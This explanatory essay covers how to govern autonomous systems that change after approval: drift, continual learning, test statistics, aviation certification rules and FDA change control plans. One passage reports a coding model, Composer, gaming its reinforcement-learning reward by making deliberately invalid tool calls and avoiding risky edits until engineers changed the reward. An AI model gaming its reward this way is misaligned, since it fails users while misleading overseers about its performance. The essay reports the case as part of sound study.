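# Governing autonomous systems that keep learning after deployment

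## What it means for a system to change after approval

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, self-steering drones, and hospital software that raises an alarm when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language-model agents are also autonomous systems. They run on the same kind of model as a chatbot, but can also take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds.

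Where a mistake could injure someone or cost a great deal, a regulator or the responsible organisation usually examines an autonomous system before it goes into service. Most approval regimes developed around products that do not change after testing. A system that uses machine learning may change because its developer retrains it, it learns from its own experience, or it accumulates notes and tools. The world may also change until the original test no longer reflects the system's work. Governing such a system means deciding which of these changes to allow, and how to notice and stop harmful ones.

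### Training and approval

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. A developer picks a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. Most current systems use neural networks, whose parameters, also called weights, are the strengths of connections between many simple computing units. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures the error, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The aim is accurate output on data that was not used in training.

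In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the system's own behaviour influences the data it receives, so the data can change even when the environment does not.

In almost all applications, they write, developers switch learning off before use. The makers of a large language model train it on a huge general collection of text, adjust it with smaller collections for particular uses and safety policies, and then freeze the weights before release. The result is a frozen model. Medical regulators say "locked", and Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, use that word for an algorithm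 that gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use. (A language model that picks its words partly at random fails the first half of that definition even when its parameters never move.)

Engineers split the examination of a product into verification and validation. Verification, in NASA's guidance for systems engineers, shows that a product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as the questions "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. A car that brakes within its specified distance passes verification, but it fails validation if the specification left out ice and the car's buyers live in Norway. Certification is an authority's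 formal decision that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. In the oversight that follows, people watch the system at work, step in when it goes wrong and switch it off if they must.

### Four ways behaviour changes

In versioned updating, the developer retrains the model in separate steps, each producing a new version that someone can test before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor updated its model, Composer, as often as every five hours. One cycle collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turned the users' reactions into rewards and adjusted all the weights by reinforcement learning. The engineers then tested the new version and released it if they saw no significant regression. In a live comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code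 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The same loop also taught Composer some unwanted behaviors. At first the engineers discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed this trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

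Some regulators approve a series of updates in advance through a change control plan, which lists the permitted changes and the test for each. This works only if everyone concerned can tell one version from the next. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers of hosted language models often change them without announcing a new version. A company whose product depends on such a model may find that the model's output format or safety limits have changed for no visible reason.

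A system that learns in operation changes itself from experience, without a release step. The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes this "learning" AI from "learned" AI. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-rotor drone that retrains its controller as it flies. The software compares the drone's actual motion with the prediction of a simple physics model and trains a small network to predict the difference. It then practises in a simulator that uses the corrected physics and starts from the drone's latest real position. As the controller improves, the software also speeds up the path that the drone must follow, within safety constraints. Peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight, with no human intervention. An inspector who approved the drone on its first lap would have assessed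 a different controller from the one flying it two minutes later.

Language models seldom keep learning after deployment now, but the technical barrier is getting lower. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters received its own weights and its graded answers, diagnosed a failure and edited the weights behind it. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The method needs only the kind of computation a model already performs to answer questions, so an operator could allow it without separate training machinery.

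An agent can also behave differently while its parameters stay the same, because its stored memory or its tools have changed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen language models a store of notes and tested them as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded. In one condition, after a failure, it also received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. With those corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rose from 0.248 to 0.397. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system, and each task appeared four times, so part of the gain came from seeing familiar requests again. More important for approval, each of the two models tested also did better when it read notes the other had written,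 so a memory store can change the behaviour of a model that never had the experiences behind the notes.

Adding tools can also change what a system is able to do after approval. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. A test of the model alone might have missed that ability. *Context Scaling* (2026) argues that material stored in memory can likewise alter behaviour after a version has passed its safety evaluation, and that failures can accumulate while the parameters stay fixed.

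Drift can occur without any change to the system. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked a widely used sepsis alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model flagged 9% of patients a day, and three weeks after, it flagged 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alarms, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020.

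Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alarms may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* does measure lost accuracy, over a slower change. In its example, 11 of 100 intensive-care patients from 2017 to 2019 have sepsis. A model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more of those 11, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89, than its performance on patients from the earlier period implied.

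*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes two forms of drift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as when a ward starts admitting sicker patients. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer, such as when a new virus produces the signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis. Software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Correcting concept drift usually requires someone to label new cases, which is expensive.

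### Why operators want learning, and what it costs

Drift is the main argument against leaving a model frozen. Ren and colleagues add physical wear, a draining battery and complex airflow, all of which make a fixed drone controller less and less suited to its aircraft. Engineers allow for this with wide safety margins, which make the drone slower. A frozen model is also vulnerable to adversaries. Fraudsters will probe a fixed filter until they find something it lets through, and it will keep letting that through until somebody retrains it.

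New learning can damage old skills. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on training neural networks, describes plasticity as a model's ability to adapt to new tasks and stability as its ability to preserve what it has learned. The two conflict because old and new skills share the same parameters, so an update that suits the new data may overwrite values an older skill depended on. Engineers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. Goemans and colleagues give it as the reason current language models are largely static, and warn that a model that kept learning could accidentally lose its safety training.

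Stability has practical value. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), a drone that met a familiar wind direction recovered within roughly one second, because it only had to recognise the condition. A comparison system that fitted a new correction each time took about five seconds.

Burgon and colleagues offer a way to measure both properties across updates. Write S(M | D) for the score of model M on test data D. Their measure of learning compares the new and old models on the new data:

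learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

A second quantity, potential, captures how much harder the new data are for the old model:

potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

Learning minus potential equals the change in score that a developer would ordinarily report. If that score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the test got easier. A third measure, retention, averages the new model's scores on earlier datasets, giving more weight to recent ones.

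They tested this on a model that classified chest X-rays while the patient population gradually changed. The unrestricted model adapted and kept its older knowledge. When they froze all but its final layer, retention held steady but overall performance declined step by step, because the model could no longer learn enough about the new patients. The trade-off is therefore mild when conditions change slowly, and more serious when they change fast or when the designer has restricted learning for safety.

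A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn well. Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks, each a choice between two kinds of object. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every time. A certification test at 3 million steps would have measured the robot at its best. The researchers prevented much of the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. This suggests that the defect comes from standard training methods and is not inherent in neural networks.

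Larger language models can be trained for longer before they get worse at learning new material. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation and tested after each round how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. The smallest model, with 5 million parameters, began to deteriorate after the first round, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. Every model eventually deteriorated. The largest had 314 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model, so saying whether a deployed system would deteriorate within its working life requires some extrapolation.

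Changing an approved model also creates paperwork, which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks as a bigger burden than the computing. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of stored numbers, so once those numbers change, the evidence describes a different model from the one in use.

### Tay

When a system keeps learning, the people who supply its experience also gain influence over it. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter. Users soon had it posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (quoted in the BBC's report *Tay*) and apologized two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

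As Neowin reported, users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and some of its worst posts came from this feature. A frozen program with the same feature would have produced them too, so the common story of a machine that learned to hate is too simple. It is hard to say how much learning contributed to the other posts. Still, no engineer at Microsoft chose the behaviour the public saw that day, and no test of the launch version could have covered everything strangers would say to it.

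The drone, the coding model and the bank's agent all pose the same difficulty for an examiner, who can inspect only the current version. The version in use next month will depend on data that do not exist yet, so nobody can test it now, and it is unclear what anyone can promise about it.

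## Why one-time certification does not cover later versions

A test result describes the version that was tested. How much of it still holds for the next version depends on how much the two differ, and fairly simple statistics can quantify this.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an examiner puts a system through n trials and sees no failure. Each trial is a situation drawn at random from those the system will meet in use, and in each one the system fails with the same unknown probability p. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner wants to know how large p could be before a clean record becomes hard to believe, and the usual threshold is a 5% chance:

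(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an examiner who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test series would have no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

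The assumptions matter as much as the arithmetic. Three thousand laps of one dry track are close to a single trial repeated 3,000 times, and they provide little evidence about performance in rain. Somebody also has to notice every failure. Finally, the failure rate p must stay the same from the first trial to the last, and learning in operation breaks this assumption. A drone that retrains its controller as it flies has a different failure rate on each lap, so 100 laps without a failure do not bound the rate on lap 101.

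Even a system that never changes needs a lot of testing if its failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. No developer leaves driving software unchanged for that long, and each change raises the question of whether the miles already driven still count as evidence.

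### How much carries over to a new version

They count in part. Take an old version and a new one, and give both the same inputs. When the new version fails on an input, either the old version failed there too, or the old version succeeded and the new one did something different. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the two versions differ

If the old version's bound was 0.1% and the new version's outputs differ on 1% of inputs, the new version's bound is 1.1%, which makes the guarantee eleven times weaker.

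This is a worst case, which occurs only if every changed output is a new mistake. Developers retrain a model to improve it, and many of the changes will be repairs. The exact relation is

new failure rate = old failure rate − share repaired + share broken

The old test record does not show how the 1% divides between repairs and breakages, so anyone relying on the old certificate alone has to assume the worst case, 1.1%.

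The difference is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answers. The developer replays logged inputs through both versions and counts the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 30 of the original 3,000 test cases, an expert needs to grade only those 30. If the new version passes them all, it has no failures in 3,000 trials of its own, which supports the 0.1% bound. This method fails if the developer used the test cases to train or select the new version, because the result then overstates its reliability.

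Replaying logs works less well for a system whose actions affect its later inputs. If an updated car brakes slightly later than the old version would, it ends up in a slightly different place, and the two versions face different inputs from then on. They therefore have to be compared over whole journeys, and small differences accumulate over a journey. Suppose a controller issues ten steering commands a second, and an update alters one command in a thousand at random. A ten-minute drive contains 6,000 commands, so only about one drive in 400 would pass without any difference. Most of the altered commands would presumably be harmless, but the bound counts every one as harmful, so it guarantees almost nothing about a whole journey.

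The alternative is to test each version afresh, which is practical only if trials can be run quickly enough. Cursor, the coding company that retrained its model as often as every five hours, could fit 3,000 trials into one cycle by running ten a minute. An aircraft manufacturer could not fly 3,000 test flights in five hours, and even that many would provide far too little evidence about the worst failures.

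### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, so demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying around the clock would need about 342,000 years, and ten thousand aircraft with identical software would need 34 years.

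In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates much below one in 10 million hours. They also rejected two apparent ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, but reaching the required rate that way would still take impossibly long tests. The second was to have separate teams write several programs for the same job and let the programs vote. If the programs failed independently, the probability of them all failing together would be the product of their small individual probabilities, and so would be tiny. But experiments had shown that separate teams tend to err on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence at such low rates would need as much testing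 as the original problem.

Simulation has since made flight hours much easier to accumulate, and a large computing cluster could plausibly run 3 billion simulated hours. The claim would then depend on the simulator's accuracy. An error in its model of icing, for example, would recur in all of those hours without producing a visible failure.

Aviation relies heavily on evidence about how engineers built a system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart assign each function a design assurance level according to the harm its failure could do. Level A covers catastrophic failures, and the required rigour falls through B, C and D. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code. When a programmer later changes one routine, engineers can use the tracing to find which requirements it affects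 and repeat only those checks, so most of the old evidence still applies.

Retraining a neural network may change every weight, so an engineer cannot isolate the affected part and recheck only that. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that a network may have thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, none of which an engineer can trace to a higher requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a related problem with coverage, the standard measure of how much of a program has been exercised by tests. Low coverage reveals untested code in ordinary software, but every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage.

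### The FAA's distinction

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays static in the operating environment, from "learning" AI, which continues to change there. The agency's concern is whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. American aviation rules rely on a designer who takes responsibility for the design and can show that it is acceptable. A designer can hardly do that for a version that the system produces by learning in flight.

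Learned AI fits the existing procedure. The developer must consider in advance the range of conditions the product will meet over its whole life, and the authority accepts a fixed version. Monitoring then continues under the same programme as for the rest of the aircraft. The developer may use data collected in service to train an improved version, but the FAA subjects each new version to safety assurance. The agency acknowledges that data from service can reveal a deficiency quickly, but that having to assure each revision limits how fast the developer can correct it. It wants future methods to make the assurance required for a revision proportionate to the change.

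The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning AI system, because the learning mechanism is part of the system and produces new versions in use. It concludes that "the safety assurance strategy will need to address the learning itself." Either the evidence would have to show that whatever the mechanism learns, within some stated limits, remains acceptable, or the system would need safeguards in its operating environment, such as a separate mechanism that overrides unsafe actions. The FAA treats both approaches as research topics. It warns that a learning system may weaken its original safety profile by picking up inaccurate information or lessons that do not generalise. It suggests that new regulations might require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

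Recurrent certification has a precedent in the periodic checks that airline pilots must pass. It would suit a system that changes little between checks, but not a drone that retrains within a single flight.

The first approvals have avoided systems that learn in operation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins product that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that required heavy computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because the stakes are low. It carries level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on what would count as compliance. Bezzecchi and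 colleagues say the agency's initial approvals will concentrate on models that are not updated after deployment. The altitude product shows that a frozen network can pass through existing procedures, at least where a mistake wastes little more than fuel.

### Europe and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines offline learning as a process that ends with a frozen model, and online learning as one in which the parameters keep changing in response to operational data. However, the paper defines its scope by type of training. It covers supervised learning, where the examples include the right answers, begins to cover unsupervised learning, where they do not, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It does not list learning in operation as a separate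 category to accept or refuse.

The procedures in Issue 02 still assume a finished model. EASA asks developers to keep separate data for training, validation and testing, to use version control so that only tested and approved models enter service, and to check recorded data for drift. For supervised learning, it will at first refuse components at levels A and B, where failures do the most harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the policy as limiting early approvals to offline supervised learning. That is slightly narrower than the text, which leaves room for unsupervised learning at level D, but both assume a frozen model. They add that EASA expects an impact analysis even when the weights stay the same and only the computer running them changes, because certification does not automatically carry over to new hardware.

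EASA has since turned some of this guidance into proposed rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation. In its own summary, EASA describes the purpose of the specifications and their link to the Act, but does not mention learning in operation.

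EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and opened it for comment until 12 August. The proposal extends the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. Including reinforcement learning does not imply permission to learn in flight, because a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it and submit it like any other fixed model. Nothing in EASA's announcement indicates that it would accept a model that keeps changing in service.

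Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been writing a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), confines the first issue to "non-adaptive" supervised learning at level C or below, and names "preventing online learning" as a way to limit risk. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that learns in operation can go from correct to incorrect without anyone releasing a new version, so its qualification may not stay valid.

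The standard is also late. The first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried about the timetable because it wanted the standard to support its rulemaking.

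The FAA reportedly objects that the draft concentrates on the development process, whereas the agency wants evidence about the deployed model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data behind it. Measurements of a finished model no longer apply once that model changes. Evidence about a process could in principle extend to later versions that the same process produces, provided someone can show that the process reliably yields safe ones. The FAA is sceptical of process evidence for frozen models, yet in its own roadmap it asks for very similar evidence once a model learns in operation. Neither authority has published an accepted method for supplying this evidence.

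The guidance for fixed models is also incomplete once they enter service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on a review of the standards and interviews with experts, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. Both authorities formally require monitoring, but they are less clear about how much deterioration should ground a function and who would decide.

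### The X-15

The history behind aviation's caution about self-adjusting control includes the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed from ordinary air to the edge of space. A controller for such a plane has to set its gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given motion. Near space, the air is so thin that the surfaces must move a long way to have any effect, but the same response in dense air would shake the aircraft violently.

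On two of the three X-15s, the pilot set the gains by hand. The third carried Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller. It raised the gain until it detected a small oscillation starting, then lowered it, which kept the response just short of instability at any height. The system worked well enough for NASA to use this aircraft for many of the highest flights, including the programme's record of 354,200 feet (108 kilometres) in 1963.

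Dennis Jenkins describes this X-15's last flight in *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (2000), a history published by NASA. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls as the pilot, Michael Adams, climbed. Near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams seems to have read an instrument as showing sideways drift when it was showing roll, and his corrections made the heading error worse. The aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

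The aircraft came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but high enough that Adams had a good chance of pulling out. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which stopped it from lowering the gain in pitch (nose-up and nose-down motion) as the air thickened. The aircraft pitched up and down with growing force and broke apart near 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread display and possible vertigo, with the electrical trouble adding to the pilot's workload. The adaptive controller caused the break-up only later, after the most dangerous part of the emergency seemed to be over.

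This was the aircraft's 65th flight. If the previous 64 had been independent and comparable trials, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of about 4.7% per flight on the risk of such a loss, which is weak evidence of safety for a crewed aircraft. They were not comparable, because the programme had never practised recovering from a hypersonic spin. The MH-96 was also a mild case of adaptation. It adjusted a handful of gains by a rule that engineers had written and could analyse on paper, and it did not carry over anything it had learned from one flight to the next. A neural network that retrains in flight can change thousands of parameters, and nobody has written down the rule that connects them to the aircraft's motion.

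### Frozen models decline too

The X-15 also shows why engineers wanted adaptive control. No single gain suited both dense air and near space, so a fixed controller would have been wrong for part of every flight. Drift causes the equivalent problem for a frozen model. The sepsis predictor that grew less accurate as its training records aged was not unusual.

Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for the same effect across 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. They trained four common types of model on each dataset, left the models unchanged and tested them on progressively later data. Performance deteriorated in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models lost accuracy gradually, while others worked well for a long period and then failed abruptly. Abrupt failures are harder for a regulator to deal with because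 they could not be predicted from a good first year.

Language models also become less accurate on questions about the news as their training data gets older. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) generated questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and put them to models with various training cutoffs. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, about the same as random guessing. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Giving the models news articles to consult could raise accuracy but did not remove the downward trend. The training text may already have described the events in the early questions, while the late questions required prediction, so the decline reflects outdated knowledge more than any loss of skill, though the distinction may not matter much to someone who relies on the answers.

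Whether a developer notices a decline can depend on what it measures. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained models to predict acute kidney injury using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate and increasingly overstated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this change, and if it treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

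The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble the situations in which the system is used. After drift they no longer do, so 3,000 clean trials from 2020 provide little evidence about a different population in 2026. EASA (2026) acknowledged the problem in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment.

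Declining performance is a stronger argument against freezing models in some fields than in others. Most of the measured declines come from hospitals, markets and the news, where people and their circumstances change. Much of what a flight controller deals with is physics, which stays the same. Traffic, sensors and airport layouts do change, but usually slowly enough for a developer to prepare and test a new version. The case for frozen models therefore looks strong in flight control, especially for functions whose failure could kill people.

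Freezing a model also makes a decline in its performance easier to investigate. Engineers can rerun the original tests, confirm that the model still gives the same answers, and look for the cause in its surroundings. When a system has been learning in operation, both the model and its surroundings have changed, so engineers must first work out which caused the decline. This is a good reason to prefer separate, testable versions to learning in operation, but it does not determine how often to update them. A hospital whose patients change every year cannot wait for a full new approval each time, so the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers get certain later changes approved in advance.

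## Approving planned changes in advance

A manufacturer that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, it argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. A company that retrained its model every three months might have to apply four times a year.

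A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviewers judge the two together. Once they have authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the agreed methods.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA introduced the idea of approving planned changes in advance in a discussion paper in April 2019. It wrote that the AI software it had authorised until then was typically locked before sale.

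In December 2022 Congress gave the plans a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect without further rules, so the FDA could authorise plans before it had finished its advice on how to write them. It published a draft of that advice in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found little difference between the two, apart from the final version's title, which covered AI in general and not only machine learning.

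The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Judging by the summary in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), it keeps the substance of the 2024 edition, including the same six worked scenarios. The guidance is only advice, although the statute behind it is binding.

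Canada and Britain have also moved toward accepting such plans. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator jointly published five guiding principles for them, including that a plan should be narrow in scope and based on evidence. Health Canada now accepts plans in licence applications for machine-learning devices. The British government has said it intends to provide for them in its device regulations.

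### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify and validate. It names three kinds that may be suitable: retraining on more data of the same type to improve performance; accepting new inputs, such as the patient's age or images from another make of scanner; and adapting the device to a particular group within the patient population the FDA has already approved, once the manufacturer has enough data on that group.

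The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four stages:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new cases, establish the right answer for each, and keep the test cases away from the developers. The test cases should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.
- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the model that may change and the event that starts the process. This might be a date, a certain quantity of new data or a sign of drift.
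- **Testing.** The manufacturer fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version, which offers some protection against a gradual decline over many updates.
- **Release.** The protocol covers installation, new labelling, notices to users and monitoring. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for rollback.

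The protocol should also commit the manufacturer to recording any update that fails its test and not releasing it. The manufacturer may rerun the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others. Two changes that are harmless separately can interfere with each other. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain its model and to support a new sensor. If the retraining data came only from the old sensor, the retrained model might do worse on readings from the new one, even though each change had passed its own test.

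### Where a plan stops

Under section 515C, a device must stay within its intended use after any planned change. The FDA generally also expects it to stay within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the agency authorised it. This is because the agency finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a purpose that nobody has yet tested.

The hypothetical scenarios show which changes the FDA would accept under a plan. The maker of software that analyses skin lesions may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification in the plan. It may not switch to thermal cameras, which the plan doesn't cover, or offer the software directly to patients. In another scenario, the maker of software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes trains it to recognise a collapsed lung as well. The maker has to make a new submission even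 though the new function is as accurate as the old one, because the plan doesn't list that change.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In one scenario, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different standard for correct answers than its protocol specifies. The FDA would require a new submission, regardless of the test results. It also expects to review most changes to the plan itself. Deviating from the plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction.

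Section 515C also applies when a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with a competitor's that has a plan. The company must use the version of the competitor's device that the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, it could base its claim of safety on updates that no regulator had examined.

### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers learning in operation, which it calls "continuous learning". The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates the model without human review, but it does not promise to authorise them. It will look at the risks and benefits of the particular device and at its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates and recommends that they discuss these plans with the agency before submitting them.

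A protocol for versioned updating can require each version to reach a pass mark before release. It is unclear how to apply this requirement to a model that adjusts itself after every patient, because there is no natural point at which to stop and test it. The manufacturer could let a copy learn in the background and install it only after it passes, but that would be versioned updating again, with software making the release decision.

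A plan may also allow versions to differ between sites. The manufacturer must then explain what local conditions justify a change, and the labelling at each site should describe the version in use there. In the ventilator scenario, the FDA accepts retraining that adapts the software to patients with a particular disorder at particular sites, after the company has checked the new recommendations against patients' outcomes.

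Local versions can fit local patients better, but each one has less evidence behind it. By the rule of three, a hospital that sees 60 relevant patients in a year and finds no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. If many hospitals all used the same version, they could pool their results to get a tighter bound.

### A patient monitor, from trigger to release

In the guidance's first scenario, intensive care software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, and its authorised plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce them. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose that the original device detects 90% of unstable episodes and that the plan sets a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points. The steps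 below combine the scenario with the guidance's general recommendations.

1. The trigger in the protocol occurs, for example when the manufacturer has gathered a set number of new patient records.
2. The manufacturer establishes which of these patients really became unstable, and separates the test records from the training records.
3. It retrains the parts of the model that the protocol allows it to change.
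4. It runs the original and retrained versions on the test records. The false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount, and the results must rule out a drop in detection to below 88%.
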